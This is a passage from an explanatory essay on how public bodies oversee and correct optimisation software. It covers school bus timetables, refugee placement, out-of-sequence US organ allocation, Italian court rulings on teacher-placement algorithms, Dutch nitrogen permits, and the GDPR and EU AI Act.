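| 11 (now) | 8:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 |
| 8 | No change | 1 hour earlier | No change | No change |
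| 7 | No change | 1 hour later | 2 hours earlier | No change |
| 7 | 1 hour later | No change | 2 hours earlier | No change |
| 7 | 1 hour later | 1 hour earlier | 1 hour earlier | 1 hour later |

The town can save three of the four buses by moving only Birch. To save the fourth, it would have to move Cedar by two hours and another school by one, or move all four schools. An optimiser that counts only buses would choose one of the last three rows, because they save all four.

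Officials can make the optimiser weigh this by putting a price on stability. Say a bus costs £48,000 a year and each route carries 40 children. Let p be the price, in pounds a year, of moving one child's start time by one hour, r(s) the number of routes at school s, and h(s, t) the number of hours between that school's current start and time t. The solver then makes this total as small as possible:

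48,000 · z + 40 · p · Σ r(s) · h(s, t) · a(s, t)

Moving Birch saves £144,000 and means an hour's change for each of 200 children, so it is worthwhile if p is below £720. Going from eight buses to seven saves another £48,000 but adds at least 320 child-hours of change, so it is worthwhile only if p is below £150. If p is between £150 and £720, the best plan moves only Birch. As with the weight for the mobile clinic, officials therefore don't need to settle on an exact figure. Families at Birch can also see how much the town would save by moving their school.

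The formula also puts the same price on moving one child by two hours as on moving two children by one hour each. If people think the two-hour change is much worse, the analyst can square the hours. At a low price, the solver would then choose the last row, which moves every school by an hour, over the rows that move Cedar by two.

Some objections are better treated as constraints on the solver. Michelle Wu, then president of Boston's city council, said during the protests that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. In the imaginary town, that rule excludes two of the three seven-bus plans, so the town can still manage with seven buses. In Boston it would probably have reduced the saving. The district could have measured the reduction by adding the rule and running the solver again, but the School Committee had already voted when Wu proposed it.

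A district cannot turn every objection into a constraint, because a rule that no school may move would leave the town with 11 buses. It has to decide which to accept, and should hear from more people than those who come to meetings. NS's random selection of 300 employees is a good model. Ito similarly suggests having a representative group of Boston residents spend several days debating the priorities.

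Penalising changes to the timetable also protects whoever benefits from the present one, which in Boston meant the wealthier neighbourhoods. One answer is to apply a smaller penalty for moving schools that have had good start times for years. Another is rotation. Boston's 1990 policy required groups of schools to rotate through the three start times every five years, which would have shared out the early starts, but the district never enforced it.

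## Setting aside a single result or changing the rule

Officials have two ways to correct a plan already in use. They can override the system's result in a single case, or they can revise the objective, the constraints or the data, which may change the result for everyone. An override is faster and lets staff act on a fact missing from the model. But in an optimised plan, changing one person's result often changes somebody else's too.

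### Moving one family

Suppose a refugee agency has to place three families in three towns that each have one vacant home. Each family has one adult looking for work, and a statistical model estimates that person's chance of finding a job in each town.

| | Tarn | Weir | Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Family B | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Family C | 40% | 45% | 25% |

The agency wants as many people as possible to find work, so the optimiser looks for the plan with the highest expected number of jobs. Of the six possible plans, the best sends A to Tarn, B to Moss and C to Weir. Their chances of finding work add up to 135 percentage points, or 1.35 expected jobs.

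A caseworker then learns that family B has close friends in Tarn. The plan gives Tarn's only home to family A, so she cannot move B there without moving A. If the agency used the model only to predict B's chances, she could correct that prediction without changing any other family's.

| Plan | Family A | Family B | Family C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tarn, 60% | Moss, 30% | Weir, 45% | 135 |
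| Swap A and B | Moss, 20% | Tarn, 50% | Weir, 45% | 115 |
| Fix B in Tarn and solve again | Weir, 50% | Tarn, 50% | Moss, 25% | 125 |

The swap affects only one other family, A, but cuts its chance of work from 60% to 20%. If A needed a clinic that Moss did not have, the swap would also break a constraint. Solving again loses fewer jobs overall, but it moves C, which had nothing to do with the request, and cuts its chance from 45% to 25%. A caseworker with only B's file would not see these effects, because B's chance rises from 30% to 50% either way.

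The agency could instead change the objective by adding a bonus of w points for any family placed in a town where it has close friends. The optimiser would then send B to Tarn if 125 + w is greater than 135, which requires a bonus of more than 10 points. To choose w, officials have to decide how many jobs they would give up to place a family near friends. With an override, they don't state that number, and they help only families whose caseworkers ask.

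### Software that places refugees

Resettlement agencies already use optimisers for this task. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) describes Annie MOORE, a program the researchers built for a US agency. It predicts employment from past cases, searches for the best set of placements within each community's capacity, and lets staff adjust the result. In tests on past arrivals, it improved predicted short-term employment by 22% to 38%.

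A similar tool, GeoMatch, also leaves the final decision to placement officers. It grew out of work by Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), who reported gains of roughly 40% to 70% when they tested their algorithm on data from past refugees in the United States and Switzerland.

Both sets of figures come from replaying old cases as if the agency had followed every recommendation, so they cannot show whether staff improve the plan when they change it. To find out, an agency could record each change staff wanted to make, choose at random whether to follow the software or the staff, and compare how many people found work in each group. It would also need to count the families who moved because of the change.

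Some of those families may not have arrived yet. Agencies place new arrivals every week, but each community's capacity has to last all year. In *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, Ahani, Gölz and colleagues found that methods that optimised mainly for current arrivals achieved less than 90% of the employment possible with hindsight, while a method that allowed for likely later arrivals achieved over 98%. An override in April could therefore use up a place that would have suited a family arriving in September, before any caseworker has a file on that family.

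### How a donated organ reaches a patient

The US transplant system has a much larger public record of overrides. Like the UK's liver scheme, it uses a ranking rule, so an override cannot disrupt a whole plan as moving family B did, but it can still deprive another patient of an organ.

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, most of them for a kidney, according to KSAT's *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). When an organ becomes available, a regional organ procurement organisation (OPO) enters the details into a national system. The system produces a match run, a list of possible recipients in order of priority. The OPO offers the organ to the first patient on the list, and the patient's hospital must quickly decide whether to accept it. If the hospital declines, the offer moves down the list. A New York Times investigation carried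 by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that this process happens about 200 times a day, with a new list for every organ.

Hospitals therefore already have a permitted way to set aside a single result, but their use of it varies widely. One large study found that patients at some hospitals got a kidney about 16 times as quickly as patients at others, partly because some surgeons are more willing to use kidneys from older or sicker donors. Patients may not hear about the refusals. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant system's complexity* (2026) reports that Katherine Screws's hospital predicted she would wait about six months for an intestine. Much later, an organ procurement organisation showed her how often hospitals declined the intestines it offered. She then joined the list at a hospital across the country and had a transplant within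 weeks.

An OPO can also stop following the list altogether. It skips the next patients and offers the organ to a hospital it expects to accept, which can then give it to any of its patients. The skipped hospitals may never learn that the organ was available. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, from the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), describes this practice as generally inconsistent with the rules. HRSA oversees the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules and runs the matching system.

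### From one organ in a hundred to almost one in five

Allocation of organs out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the board member who leads the OPTN's work on the problem. Other counts for 2024 are slightly higher, including the figure of over 9,000 organs, or nearly 20%, in the U.S. Digital Corps' *Conducting data-driven oversight to improve efficiency and fairness in the organ transplant system*. The OPTN settled how to count these cases only in June 2025, according to its 2024 kidney report from SRTR, the national transplant registry, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

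The best evidence is on kidneys. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) counted 328 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants. Organ procurement organisations also began to leave the list much sooner, at a median position of 29 in 2024 compared with 466 in 2020.

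One hospital may have several patients near the top of the list, so position 29 does not mean that 28 hospitals had refused. In 2024 an OPO had typically approached nine or ten hospitals before it stopped following the list. OPOs also differed greatly in how often they did this. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, a study of 2022 and 2023, found that some OPOs never allocated kidneys out of sequence, while one did so for 43% of its kidneys, and that five OPOs accounted for 29% of all cases.

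### Whether skipping patients saves organs

OPOs say they bypass the list to keep organs from going to waste. A kidney deteriorates while an OPO works through hundreds of refusals, and about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. In its statement on the Times investigation, the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations calls the practice a rescue pathway. It argues that regulations require OPOs to pursue every organ, while hospitals have reasons to refuse the complicated ones.

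This argument is strong when a kidney would otherwise be discarded, because the skipped patients lose nothing and somebody gains a transplant. But if someone further down the list would have accepted the kidney, the override only moves it from one patient to another. Suppose an organ procurement organisation (OPO) skips patients for 100 kidneys, 30 of which would otherwise have been discarded. The result is 30 extra transplants and 70 kidneys that go to different patients. The case for the practice depends on the real proportion, which is unknown.

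Yu and colleagues came closest to estimating it by comparing pairs of kidneys from the same donor. In 4,313 cases, one kidney went to a patient by the normal route and the other went out of sequence. Both kidneys came from a donor of the same age, with the same illnesses and cause of death, so the donor's general health cannot explain why only one needed rescuing. Yet in these cases, too, the median position at which OPOs left the list fell from 393 to 28.

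In 2024 only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, although an OPO worried about finding a taker might be expected to call there. Over the whole period, kidneys placed out of sequence travelled further than their partners and spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4. Patient and kidney survival were about the same in both groups.

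These findings cast serious doubt on the idea that most of the kidneys needed rescuing, but they do not settle the question. Yu and colleagues had no data on injuries or unusual anatomy affecting only one of the two kidneys, and they accept that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. The two kidneys also may not have been equally easy to place, because about 58% of those placed out of sequence were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant because the vein is shorter. The study of 2022 and 2023 found that hospitals had declined a third of the out-of-sequence kidneys at least 100 times each, so those kidneys probably were at risk of going unused.

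HRSA's evidence against allocating organs out of sequence is weaker. HRSA points out that the share of organs going unused rose along with out-of-sequence allocation. But more donors are now older or sicker, which would tend to increase both. Without the overrides, even more organs might have gone unused.

*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) provides more recent and somewhat more informative figures, comparing two years of kidney transplants. The index runs from 0% to 100%, and a higher figure means that the kidney will probably not last as long.

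| Donor index | Out of sequence, year to October 2024 | Out of sequence, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| All kidneys | 20.2% | 16.8% |

OPOs overrode the list less often, and the share of kidneys that reached a patient rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. Overrides fell only for the better kidneys, where fear of waste is hardest to justify. One would expect this if many of the earlier overrides had been unnecessary.

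However, the formula for the index changed at the start of the second year, moving many kidneys from one row to another. OPOs also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys. If they had become less willing to recover doubtful kidneys, the share used would have risen even without better placement, and the number of transplants did fall slightly. He and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the new formula from those of other changes.

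### Who gained from the overrides

In the pairs that Yu and colleagues studied, the patients who received a kidney out of sequence differed noticeably from those who received the other kidney.

| | Partner kidney, in sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
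| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black patients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Part of the gap arises because the list ranks patients mainly by waiting time. Almost anyone at position 462 will have waited less than someone at position 9, even if every hospital in between has properly declined. A fairer comparison would be with the patient who would have received the second kidney if the OPO had continued down the list.

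Insurance and education earn no points on the list, but they may help people to join it before they need dialysis, so they could also differ between the top and the middle without anybody favouring wealthier patients on purpose. The figures still show that many separate decisions, each with a plausible reason, moved kidneys towards people who were better off, a pattern that no single case file would have revealed.

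*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the person who sets a system's goals from the person who approves its individual decisions. The second person may have different values or lack information about the goals. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, that person could significantly change the overall outcome even when allowed to depart from only a limited number of the algorithm's recommendations.

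Limiting the number of overrides does not guarantee that they will have little effect, so somebody has to check them together. Suppose a programme chooses 100 people from 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those chosen come from one district. An overseer may make ten swaps. If each swap replaces someone from that district with someone from elsewhere, only 20 of the 1,000 results change, but the district loses a third of its places.

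### When nobody can review the exceptions

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a peer review committee and the contractor that ran the organ allocation system used to examine each decision by an organ procurement organization (OPO) to depart from the waiting list order. By early 2025, there were too many of these decisions for them to examine each one closely.

The records were also poor. When an OPO skips a patient, it enters a code to explain why, and one of the codes is "Other, specify". For 2020 to 2024, Yu and colleagues found more than a million entries under that code with notes such as "expedited" or "open offer". According to the OPTN's own plan for dealing with the problem, staff would have to read these notes by hand, because the code also has innocent uses. According to the same plan, the system has no reliable record of the timing of events around the donation, since OPOs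 have 30 days to complete the file. A reviewer may therefore be unable to establish the main fact she needs, which is whether a kidney was running out of time when the OPO began to skip patients.

Hospitals that receive kidneys allocated out of sequence may not know the reason either. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) studied transplants at the University of Wisconsin, where all four of them work, but had no standardised data on why the kidneys had been allocated out of sequence.

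Wider research suggests that reviewers would struggle even with better records. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit the justification and evidence to public review. In a September 2025 paper on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also warned against assuming that a human reviewer is enough.

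Very little of this work concerns optimisers. Much of Green's evidence is about predictions for one person at a time, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the experiment by Tschiatschek and colleagues also used decisions about individuals. Optimisers would probably be harder to oversee in this way, because a reviewer has to judge both whether the original result was wrong and how changing it would affect other people. This is an inference from how the software works, and nobody has shown it with data on staff overriding a real plan.

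### Turning an exception into a rule

On 21 February 2025, the US health secretary ordered the OPTN to deal with allocation out of sequence. The directive told the network to clarify its rules, plan how to make its members comply, and propose a public tool showing how often patients lose access to organs in this way. It also asked for a ban on "batched" offers and a proper definition of an offer. The health department separately rejected the legal defence that a provision about avoiding waste lets OPOs make offers out of order. It said the provision applies to transplant hospitals, which may redirect an organ in some circumstances.

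The rate soon began to fall. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives a rate of 15.2% for all organs in June 2025, down from 19% in 2024. HRSA published a dashboard that August with figures for each OPO, and the U.S. Digital Corps, whose staff helped build it, reports a further reduction since then. The dashboard may well have helped, but much of the decline came before it and may have had more to do with the directive and the press coverage, which both date from early 2025.

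Telling OPOs to follow the list does not solve the problem that led them to override it. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers have linked the rise in overrides to two changes that happened at about the same time. A new rule ranked patients within circles around the donor's hospital, and regulators began to judge OPOs by different measures, including how many organs are transplanted. In the network's plan, the OPTN committee responsible for operations and safety similarly described the overrides as an attempt to reduce waste in a system not equipped for increasingly complex donors.

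The remedy under discussion is to write the exception into the rules. The OPTN (2026), in its summary of a January board meeting, describes a proposed fast route for kidneys that are hard to place. A kidney would qualify by meeting set thresholds, and hospitals would have limited time to decide. Several hospitals could consider the kidney at once, but it would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital had said yes.

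Asking hospitals at the same time could save a lot of time while still following the order. If ten hospitals each take half an hour to reply, asking them one after another could take five hours, but asking them together takes 30 minutes. If the fourth, seventh and ninth all accept, the fourth hospital's patient gets the kidney. Under the present practice, an OPO might have called the ninth hospital first because it usually agrees.

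The threshold will be difficult to choose. If a kidney qualifies only after 100 refusals, it may already have spent too long in storage. If it qualifies after ten, good kidneys may also take the fast route, and hospitals could learn to refuse kidneys at first and wait for that route. *Fixing a Mismatch* instead suggests giving nearby older patients priority for older kidneys. Surgeons could then place such a kidney quickly while following the list. But this would also change the order for patients whom no OPO has ever skipped, so it needs a wider debate than a fast route does.

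Yu's co-author Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon, said in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) that there is very little debate about the need for some kind of rescue pathway. Even so, the network has moved slowly. Its proposals were still conceptual in January 2026. They were advancing in April, according to the OPTN's summary of that month's board meeting, but putting them into practice depended heavily on computer systems and timing.

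### Two corrections to the lung score

The same network has revised a rule much faster. In March 2023 it introduced a new score for patients waiting for a lung. The score adds up points for factors such as medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, distance, and features that make a patient hard to match, including blood type. Patients with blood type O can safely receive lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can also go to patients with other blood types, so type O patients face more competition for the lungs they can use.

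Monitoring after the launch showed that the new score put type O patients at a disadvantage. The network changed the blood-type points that September, about six months after the launch.

An override would have been a poor remedy here. Suppose a type O patient has 40 points, a type A patient has 41, and both could use the same type O lung. An OPO that thought the score was unfair could skip the type A patient, but another OPO with the same two patients might not. Giving every type O patient two extra points would put the type O patient first wherever this situation arose. The type A patient would still come first if she had 43 points because she was more urgently ill, whereas an OPO that had decided to favour type O patients might have skipped her anyway.

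The network corrected the lung score quickly because it was already monitoring the figure that showed the fault, and because the remedy was to change some numbers in a formula. A kidney pathway needs new definitions, software and working habits at more than 50 OPOs. The group that the lung score put at a disadvantage was also clearly defined, so it could be monitored. If the score had instead disadvantaged people who live far from a hospital and have no car, the figures might not have identified them.

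Revising a rule quickly can also cause problems. In 2026 the network changed the lung score again, this time to reduce how far lungs travel. According to the OPTN's summary of its February meeting, the board approved the change as an emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. Patient groups objected in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026). They were concerned that the network appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of its own lung committee, and argued that allocation out of sequence had largely resolved itself for lungs. The network's aim was reasonable, since a lung that travels less far is easier to deliver in time. But a rule applies to every patient on the list, so people outside the board have a stronger claim to be heard before a rule changes than before a single override.

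### Choosing between them

An override suits an urgent case with an unusual fact that staff can check. If a pupil breaks her leg, a school district can send a minibus to her door for six weeks without redesigning its routes. If 20 families ask for a different stop because the road to the current one has no pavement, the model is missing a constraint. Twenty separate exceptions would not help other families who have the same problem but have not asked.

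How often staff give the same reason is therefore a useful signal. When OPOs departed from the list for one organ in a hundred, reviewers could look at every case. Once they did so for nearly one in five, the exceptions had become a second way of allocating organs, with no published rules. An agency could decide in advance to review the model after, for example, ten overrides for the same reason within three months. Having a threshold matters more than the exact number, because each override may look reasonable to the person who makes it.

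The review may find that the rule is right and the overrides are wrong. Staff may be avoiding an inconvenient task, or giving way to whoever complains most. In that case the agency should restrict the overrides and leave the model unchanged.

Software for overriding an optimised plan should also do more than let caseworkers type in a new result. When the caseworker asks to send family B to Tarn, the software should fix that placement, recalculate the rest of the plan and show her which other families would move and how their chances would change. It could offer both the new plan with the best overall score and the one that moves the fewest families, as in the table for the three families. If she goes ahead, it should record her reason and the effect on A and C so that a later review can take both into account.

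Until a revision is ready, staff may have to keep making exceptions. The OPTN expected to need 14 to 19 months just to revise the codes for refused and skipped offers and train people to use them. In the meantime, an agency could issue a temporary instruction specifying which cases qualify, who may approve them and when the instruction expires. For kidneys, the instruction might allow an OPO to depart from the list only after a set number of hospitals had refused, and require the OPO to record the time and offer the kidney first to any hospital that had accepted the donor's other one.

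## What courts and regulators require

Someone who loses out under a plan and cannot get an override may go to court. Judges could ask officials to explain how the search reached the plan, disclose the assumptions behind it, or justify the result. No official could explain every step of a large search, so requiring this by law would in effect ban optimisers. Officials can disclose assumptions and justify results if they prepare. US nondelegation law, as Coglianese and Lehr read it, requires little more than a stated goal. European courts have asked for more, and one of their fullest discussions of the subject came in a case involving Italian schoolteachers.

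### Teachers sent far from home

A 2015 law known as the "good school" reform let Italy's education ministry hire teachers across the country on permanent contracts, and the ministry used software to decide where they went. Blitz Quotidiano's *Scuola, algoritmo segreto per spostare insegnanti precari* reports that 71,000 applicants waited for the results, and that the software used their stated preferences first and then their scores.

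That order can matter a great deal. Suppose Bari, Lecce and Turin each have one post, and three teachers apply.

| Teacher | Score | Order of preference | Preference first | Score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | Bari, Lecce, Turin | Bari | Bari |
| Bruno | 80 | Bari, Lecce, Turin | Turin | Lecce |
| Carla | 50 | Lecce, Bari, Turin | Lecce | Turin |

If preferences come first, Carla gets Lecce because nobody else made it their first choice. Bruno has 30 more points but goes to the other end of the country. Either version of the rule can be stated in one sentence, and Bruno could check his own result if the ministry told him which version it had used and who else had applied.

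The ministry also filled the posts in phases. One phase covered vacancies left over from ordinary recruitment, and the next, a few weeks later, covered extra posts. Some teachers hired in the earlier phase got posts hundreds of kilometres from home, in a type of school where they had never worked, while colleagues with lower scores later got posts near home. The phases alone could have caused this, even without a fault in the code, because the higher-scoring teachers had already taken posts elsewhere when those near home came up.

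In 2016 the ministry used software again, this time for a national round of transfers. Teachers who sued said it had ignored their preferences and sent them to distant provinces, although the provinces they had asked for had free posts. The ministry replied that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own instructions.

*Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) classifies the teacher-placement software as a rule-based system, which applies if–then rules fixed in advance. The software was therefore closer to a ranking or matching procedure than to an optimiser, and its results should have been easier to explain.

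### What the source code showed

Gilda, a teachers' union, asked to see the software for the 2016 transfers, and the ministry refused. In February 2017 TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome, recognised a right of access to the algorithm, as Fasano notes in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione*. The union then commissioned four engineers to examine the code.

Molise Tabloid, a local news outlet, published the union's account of what the engineers found. The program used COBOL for one phase of the transfers and C for the other three, and was far more convoluted than the simple task required. Some lines of code were missing, as was the documentation for the database that held the inputs and results. The engineers could not tell whether the ministry or its contractor had run the teachers' data through the program. They concluded that it was impossible to check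 fully how the ministry had used the algorithm.

The review is evidence that source code alone is not enough to check a decision. The ministry had handed over its code, and four specialists still could not verify the results. To check a posting, a teacher would have needed the rules in plain words, the list of posts, and the scores and preferences of the people competing for them. The union took the review as proof that the software had caused the wrong postings, but the evidence for that is weaker. The union was a party to the dispute, and if a complete check was impossible, the specialists could hardly have traced one teacher's posting to one fault.

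### Two Italian courts disagree

TAR Lazio objected to automation itself. It set out its reasons in 2018 and repeated them in May 2019, when it annulled another set of teacher transfers (*No all’utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi*, 2019). The judges held that officials may not hand a procedure over to an "impersonal" mechanism that cannot assess individual cases, however large or complicated the procedure is. In their view, an algorithm can never protect people's rights to take part in a procedure, see the documents and receive reasons. Without reasons, neither the teacher nor a judge can follow how officials reached the decision.

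Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, took a different view in April 2019, when it decided a case about the 2015 hiring in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). The judges thought the law should generally encourage software that goes straight to a final decision where officials apply objective criteria to large numbers of applications, because it saves time and prevents careless or dishonest officials from interfering. They treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form. Officials must therefore use their discretion when they design the algorithm, and it must give a definite answer in every possible case, however unlikely.

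An administrative rule has to be public, so the judges required the algorithm to be "knowable". Officials must disclose who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. They must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, in words that citizens and judges can understand. Fasano argues that officials should write this explanation at the planning stage, before anyone asks for it. The teachers won because nobody could tell why people had not received what they could legitimately expect from their place in the ranking.

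In December 2019 the Consiglio di Stato, in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), upheld one of TAR Lazio's decisions on the 2016 transfers but replaced its reasoning. The judges refused to apply every detail of Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure to algorithms, and called for a less emotional approach than comparisons with Orwell. They saw no reason to limit software to decisions that involve no discretion. Drawing on EU data protection law, they set out three principles:

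- People have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- A decision that significantly affects someone must not rest on the software alone. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.
- The algorithm must not discriminate, and officials may have to correct the input data to prevent this.

The ministry lost because it had assumed that whatever the software did was lawful. The judges said it had to show this, at least by explaining the instructions it had given and how the software carried them out. They also rejected commercial secrecy as a defence, because a company that supplies software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require.

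Both courts ruled for the teachers, but the difference in their reasoning matters to a public body that wants to use an optimiser. TAR Lazio's reasoning would have ruled out the transfers even if they had been perfectly explained, while the Consiglio di Stato's might have allowed them. The higher court's own judgments are not entirely consistent. In April it praised procedures without human intervention, but in December it required a human who could reject the result.

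Neither judgment concerned a solver's search. The April judgment requires judges to assess the whole computer process, including how people built it and entered, validated and managed the data. An expert could examine all of that without following a solver's steps, so the Italian rule seems to require understanding the assumptions and justifying the result.

It may be harder to explain why an optimiser's result disappointed one person's expectations. If parents at Birch asked why their school starts at 9:30, publishing the town's entire model would not answer them, because two other start times would also need seven buses. The town could avoid this by adopting a tie-breaking rule before running the solver, such as choosing the schedule with the fewest child-hours of change. With the current start times and 40 children on each route, the three seven-bus schedules involve 520, 560 and 720 child-hours,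 and the one with 520 starts Birch at 9:30. Parents might dislike the rule, but they could read it, and a court could decide whether it was reasonable.

### Publishing the assumptions

Dutch judges have been more specific about what officials must publish. Their leading case concerned nitrogen, which drifts from farms, roads and other sources onto protected nature areas and damages them. In July 2015 the Netherlands began a programme to reduce this pollution while still allowing some new activities. Software called AERIUS calculated how much extra nitrogen a project would deposit on each hectare of sensitive habitat.

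Projects that added at most a tiny amount of nitrogen needed no permission, those that added slightly more had to notify the authorities, and those that added more than one mole per hectare a year generally needed a permit. For permits, AERIUS checked whether the area had enough room left for the deposit, then subtracted it from what remained. An official could grant the permit on the basis of this calculation, without a separate ecological study of the project. AERIUS calculated deposits and tracked the remaining room rather than searching for a best plan, but its results depended on modelling assumptions, as an optimiser's do.

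The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a judgment by the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, describes several assumptions and choices behind a programme on nitrogen deposits. The programme assumed economic growth of 2.5%. Officials calculated that new measures on farms would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes by 2020, but counted on only 6.4 in case the measures fell short. They then made half of the expected fall in nitrogen deposits available for new projects. If the measures had cut emissions by only 3.2 kilotonnes, the new projects could have used up roughly the whole improvement. Someone checking the calculation for a single farm would not have found this risk.

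According to Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, the 2017 judgment confirmed a recent line of Dutch cases. When officials prepare a decision partly by computer, they must publish all the choices, data and assumptions behind it, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that others can examine them. Otherwise the public body has an unfair advantage over anyone who challenges the decision, and the judge struggles to review it.

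The judges also asked for better support for some of the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme, according to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600617* (2018), a later judgment in the same dispute. RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, had found that AERIUS processed emissions and modelled deposits correctly, but it also manages AERIUS, so its check was not independent. Even a perfect check of the calculation would not have shown whether farms would make the expected cuts.

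Of the rules considered here, the Dutch duty to publish is probably the easiest to apply to an optimiser, because it concerns the assumptions and does not require anyone to follow the optimiser's search. Under such a duty, Jefferson County would have had to publish the "60?" it entered for the seconds at each stop, and a bus driver could have told the district what was wrong with it. But publication helps only if somebody with the right knowledge reads the figures in time.

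### Why a formula does not explain a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check gave her a poor credit score. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the score, told her that it had given some of her social and demographic data "equal weighting", but withheld further details, citing trade secrecy.

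An Austrian court asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert's answer included the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check that this information was accurate.

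The CJEU put more emphasis on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

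This suits optimisers better than it may seem, because the judges did not treat a full account of the steps as the ideal explanation. The imaginary refugee agency that sent family B to Moss could give the family its objective as a formula and a log of the solver's steps, but the family would still not know why it was going there. A better explanation would be that the family's chance of finding work is 30% in Moss and 50% in Tarn, but Tarn has only one home, and giving it to family B would have reduced the expected number of jobs across all three families from 1.35 to 1.25. The family could then dispute the 50% figure, or argue that having friends in Tarn should count.

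That explanation also reveals something about the other families. With only three, B might work out A's or C's chances from the totals. The GDPR requires organisations to respect other people's rights, including trade secrets, when they give someone a copy of their data. But one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) says that these protections should not lead an organisation to withhold all information. An agency placing hundreds of families could more safely give the effect on the total.

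The right covers only decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. A school timetable that a board debates and approves would probably not be covered, even if it changed thousands of children's mornings. A work roster that goes straight from the software to a particular train guard might be covered.

### Whether an optimiser counts as AI

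Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people should be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output correctly. They should also be aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, and be able to disregard a result or stop the system.

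Article 14 does not require overseers to follow the system's search. Its requirements partly overlap with the five tests of understanding, especially recognising false inputs and knowing when to stop. It does not expressly require anyone to state the trade-offs the system makes, although a court might count a model's main omissions among its "limitations". Green's doubts about human reviewers also apply here.

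These requirements apply only if the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. An optimiser seems to fit, since it takes a problem and works out a plan. However, a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and people wrote every rule an optimiser follows.

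The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) can be read as both including and excluding optimisation systems. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and paragraph 24 gives optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. Yet paragraphs 42 to 45 exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, on the ground that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Many years of use may be a sign that a system falls into this category. Paragraph 48 says that classical heuristics may also fall outside the definition, but its example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, which is a form of search.

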